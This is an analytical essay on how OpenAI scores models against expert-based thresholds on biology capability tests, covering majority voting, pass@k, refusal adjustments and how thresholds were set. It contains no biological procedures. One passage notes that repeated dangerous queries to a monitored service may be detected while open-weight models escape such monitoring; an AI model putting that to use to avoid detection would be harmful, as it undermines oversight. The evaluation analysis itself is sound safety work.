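A novice who asks an AI model for laboratory advice usually can't tell a right answer from a wrong one without running an experiment, whereas an attacker who captures a flag knows at once that the attempt worked. But the novice can ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. OpenAI has scored models on biology questions this way, and it uses a vote of human experts to set one of its thresholds.

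### OpenAI's four thresholds

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High biological capability if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack. In July 2026, OpenAI therefore gave the GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) four tests of practical knowledge and compared the scores with "indicative thresholds" based on human experts.

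| Test | Questions | Threshold | Source of the threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 60, with four choices each | 80% | Experts' most common answer | 84.1% (Terra) |
| ProtocolQA | 108, with written answers | 54% | 80th-percentile expert | 43.5% (Sol) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, with written answers | 36.4% | 80th-percentile expert | 48.0% (Sol) |
| Virology | 350, select every true statement | 31% | Roughly the 80th-percentile expert | 55.5% (Sol) |

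The 80th-percentile expert did better than about 80% of the experts tested. At least one model passed the threshold on three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated all three models as High. It also considered other evidence, including earlier studies of whether AI helps people in a real laboratory.

These tests are still fairly current. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a virology test. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, found mixed changes in biological capability from earlier models, with no distinct jump.

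OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer in Terra's 84.1% score, to avoid underestimating a model that knows an answer but declines to give it. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65% without this adjustment and 83.8% with it, so it refused or avoided about 19% of the questions. It was right on 80% of the questions it did answer (65 out of 81.2). If the refused questions were no harder for it than the rest, its score without refusals would have been almost exactly at the threshold.

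Terra's margin is also small, about two and a half questions out of 60. That is less than one standard error if the questions are a sample from a larger set of similar questions. OpenAI thinks random variation may explain why Terra scored below the older GPT-5.5.

### Single answers or votes

OpenAI's written description of the GPT-5.6 tacit-knowledge test doesn't specify whether the score comes from single answers or a vote. One run through the 60 questions could give 83.3% (50 right) or 85% (51 right), but not the reported 84.1%. Unless OpenAI left out some questions, it must have averaged several runs, and each run could have used either one answer per question or a vote.

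OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 69% on the tacit-knowledge test with consensus@10, which takes the most common of ten answers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, says OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini used consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology questions.

Majority voting doesn't necessarily raise a model's score. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. They found that taking more votes didn't improve its score on the tacit-knowledge test. The model may have given the same answer nearly every time, or voting may have helped on some questions and hurt on others. The total score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

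A single answer may draw on several attempts. GPT-5.5 Pro runs the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with extra parallel computing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67% (49 out of 60) on the tacit-knowledge test, while GPT-5.5 scored below 80% before any adjustment for refusals.

### Voting among several answers

The 50% threshold for majority voting applies only when every answer is simply right or wrong. On a question with four choices, the right answer just needs more votes than any other choice.

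Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, the most common wrong answer 35%, and each of the other two answers 12.5%. The table shows the approximate chance that the right answer wins the vote, with ties broken at random. The last column shows the same chance when the right answer has 35% and the most common wrong answer has 40%.

| Votes | Right answer 40%, best wrong answer 35% | Right answer 35%, best wrong answer 40% |
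|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 32 | 63% | 37% |
| 100 | 72% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% |

With enough votes, the model's most frequent answer nearly always wins, whether or not it is right. But 32 votes are too few to ensure this when the top two answers are so close. A 32-answer vote even helps slightly when the right answer is the second most frequent, because as votes are added, the two unpopular answers stop winning before the most frequent answer starts to win consistently.

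If the right answer has share a and the best wrong answer has a smaller share b, the number of votes needed is roughly

votes = z² × (a + b − (a − b)²)/(a − b)²

Here z comes from the normal distribution and is 0.44 for a 67% chance that the right answer wins and 0.84 for an 80% chance. The example requires about 58 votes in total for a 67% chance and about 210 for an 80% chance. If the shares were 45% and 30%, about 23 votes would be enough for an 80% chance.

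To predict the result of a vote, an evaluator therefore needs to know how often the model gives each wrong answer, as well as its single-attempt success rate p. With enough votes, the correct answer will win if the model gives it 28% of the time and each of three wrong answers 24% of the time, but it will lose if the model gives it 45% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time.

Majority voting can also miss knowledge that pass@k would reveal. A model with p = 35% has a 98.7% chance of giving the right answer at least once in ten attempts, even if a vote over 1,000 samples almost always selects a wrong answer. An expert who would recognise the right answer could use such a model.

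Pass@k isn't a good alternative on multiple-choice questions, because someone who guesses at random among four choices has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Pass@k is more informative on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where a random guess would rarely be right.

### A share of questions is not a response probability

OpenAI's 80% threshold on the tacit-knowledge test is the share of 60 questions on which the experts' most common answer was correct. It differs from RP80, which refers to an 80% chance of success on one question. A model that answers each question once could average 80% by having an 80% chance on every question, or by always getting 48 questions right and always missing the other 12.

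| How the model averages 80% on single answers | Score with many votes | Questions that meet RP67 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on 48 questions, never right on the other 12 | 80% | 48 |
| Right 80% of the time on every question | Almost 100% | 60 |
| Always right on 40 questions; on the other 20, right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer | 67% | 40 |

All three models would be exactly at OpenAI's threshold if OpenAI scored single answers. If it scored majority votes, the model that is right 80% of the time on every question would pass easily, and the one that repeats the same wrong answers would score well below the threshold.

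Success counts for each question would show which questions meet RP67. To show how a majority vote would turn out, OpenAI would also have to publish how often the model chose each wrong answer. It could replace the text of the questions and answers with numbers and letters to avoid revealing anything dangerous.

### A panel of experts against one model

In earlier OpenAI reports, the median expert scored 57% on the tacit-knowledge test (*o1 system card*, 2024) and the 80th-percentile expert scored 63% (*o3 and o4 mini system card*). The experts' most common answers therefore scored 23 points higher than the median expert and got about ten more questions right than the 80th-percentile expert.

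Experts probably gain so much from voting because they have worked on different things, so the knowledge of some often outweighs the mistakes of others. Repeated answers from one model all come from the same training, so voting can remove random variation between them but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

The experts' vote was also wrong on 12 of the 60 questions, for a score of 80%. OpenAI says only people who have tried the procedure themselves know the answers to the troubleshooting questions, so colleagues who were guessing could outvote the one expert with the right experience. If the experts could talk to each other, they might listen to that person, so 80% probably understates what they could achieve as a team.

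If a model gives one answer per question, the closest human comparison is one expert, not a panel. OpenAI's High level concerns help for novices, and a novice who could ask a typical expert every question would get 57% right, so 80% is a demanding threshold by that standard. Choosing among four answers is easier than solving a problem in a laboratory, which is an argument for a high threshold but doesn't explain why it should equal the score of an expert vote.

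On the tacit-knowledge test, o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' most common answer. It would have passed if OpenAI had used the 80th-percentile expert as the threshold, as OpenAI now does on the other three tests. Passing probably wouldn't have changed o3's classification as below High, since it also missed the 54% threshold on ProtocolQA. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, three months after it released o3.

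OpenAI has also described the 54% ProtocolQA threshold in two ways. It now attributes the figure to the 80th-percentile expert, but its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) call it the "consensus" of experts. Wallace and colleagues, whose paper accompanied the gpt-oss card, also attribute it to the 80th percentile. That is more plausible, because experts' written answers are hard to count as votes. The median expert scored 42%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 43.5% is slightly better than a typical expert's score, though below the threshold.

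Other test conditions should also be the same for humans and models. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of an earlier OpenAI report, notes that human experts had internet access on one test, while it was unclear whether the model did. In the virology test, the conditions favoured the humans. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that each virologist answered only questions matched to their expertise. They still averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. GPT-5.6 Sol's 55.5% is therefore strong evidence that it beats individual experts on such questions.

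### When a vote fits the threat

Majority voting is a realistic way to score a model if its user can't check the answers but can easily ask again. The user also learns how consistent the model is. If 31 of 32 answers agree, the model is at least answering consistently, whereas a 13-to-11 split is a reason not to rely on the winning answer. A careful novice could act only on the consistent answers, although those may still be wrong.

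When answers are free text, a novice might need another AI model to group answers that mean the same thing before counting the votes. On the virology test, a question with ten true-or-false statements has 1,024 possible answers. Wrong votes can spread across many of these, so the right answer might win with a small share of the votes.

Evaluators also need a rule for handling refusals. If a model refuses 45% of the time and gives the right answer 40% of the time, a refusal wins the vote. A user would ignore the refusals, so an evaluator who wants to imitate that user should discard them before counting votes. It is better still to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

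OpenAI has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, so someone who asks the same dangerous question 32 times may be easier to detect than someone who asks it once. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can ask as often as they like without the developer knowing. Majority voting over hundreds of answers is therefore a more realistic test for open-weight models than for models available only through a monitored service.

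Pass@k fits a user who can test several suggestions. OpenAI uses it in one of its tests for the Critical level, which covers helping experts to develop new and highly dangerous threats. Each question has five candidate proteins, one of which works, and the threshold is a pass@4 of 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. OpenAI justifies the threshold partly by arguing that errors compound over a long project, so each step needs a fairly high success rate. But a pass@4 of 30% requires a single-attempt success rate of only 8.5% if every question is equally hard. Someone who tested four of the five proteins at random would find the working one 80% of the time. Single-attempt success is the better measure for a long project in which every step has to work.
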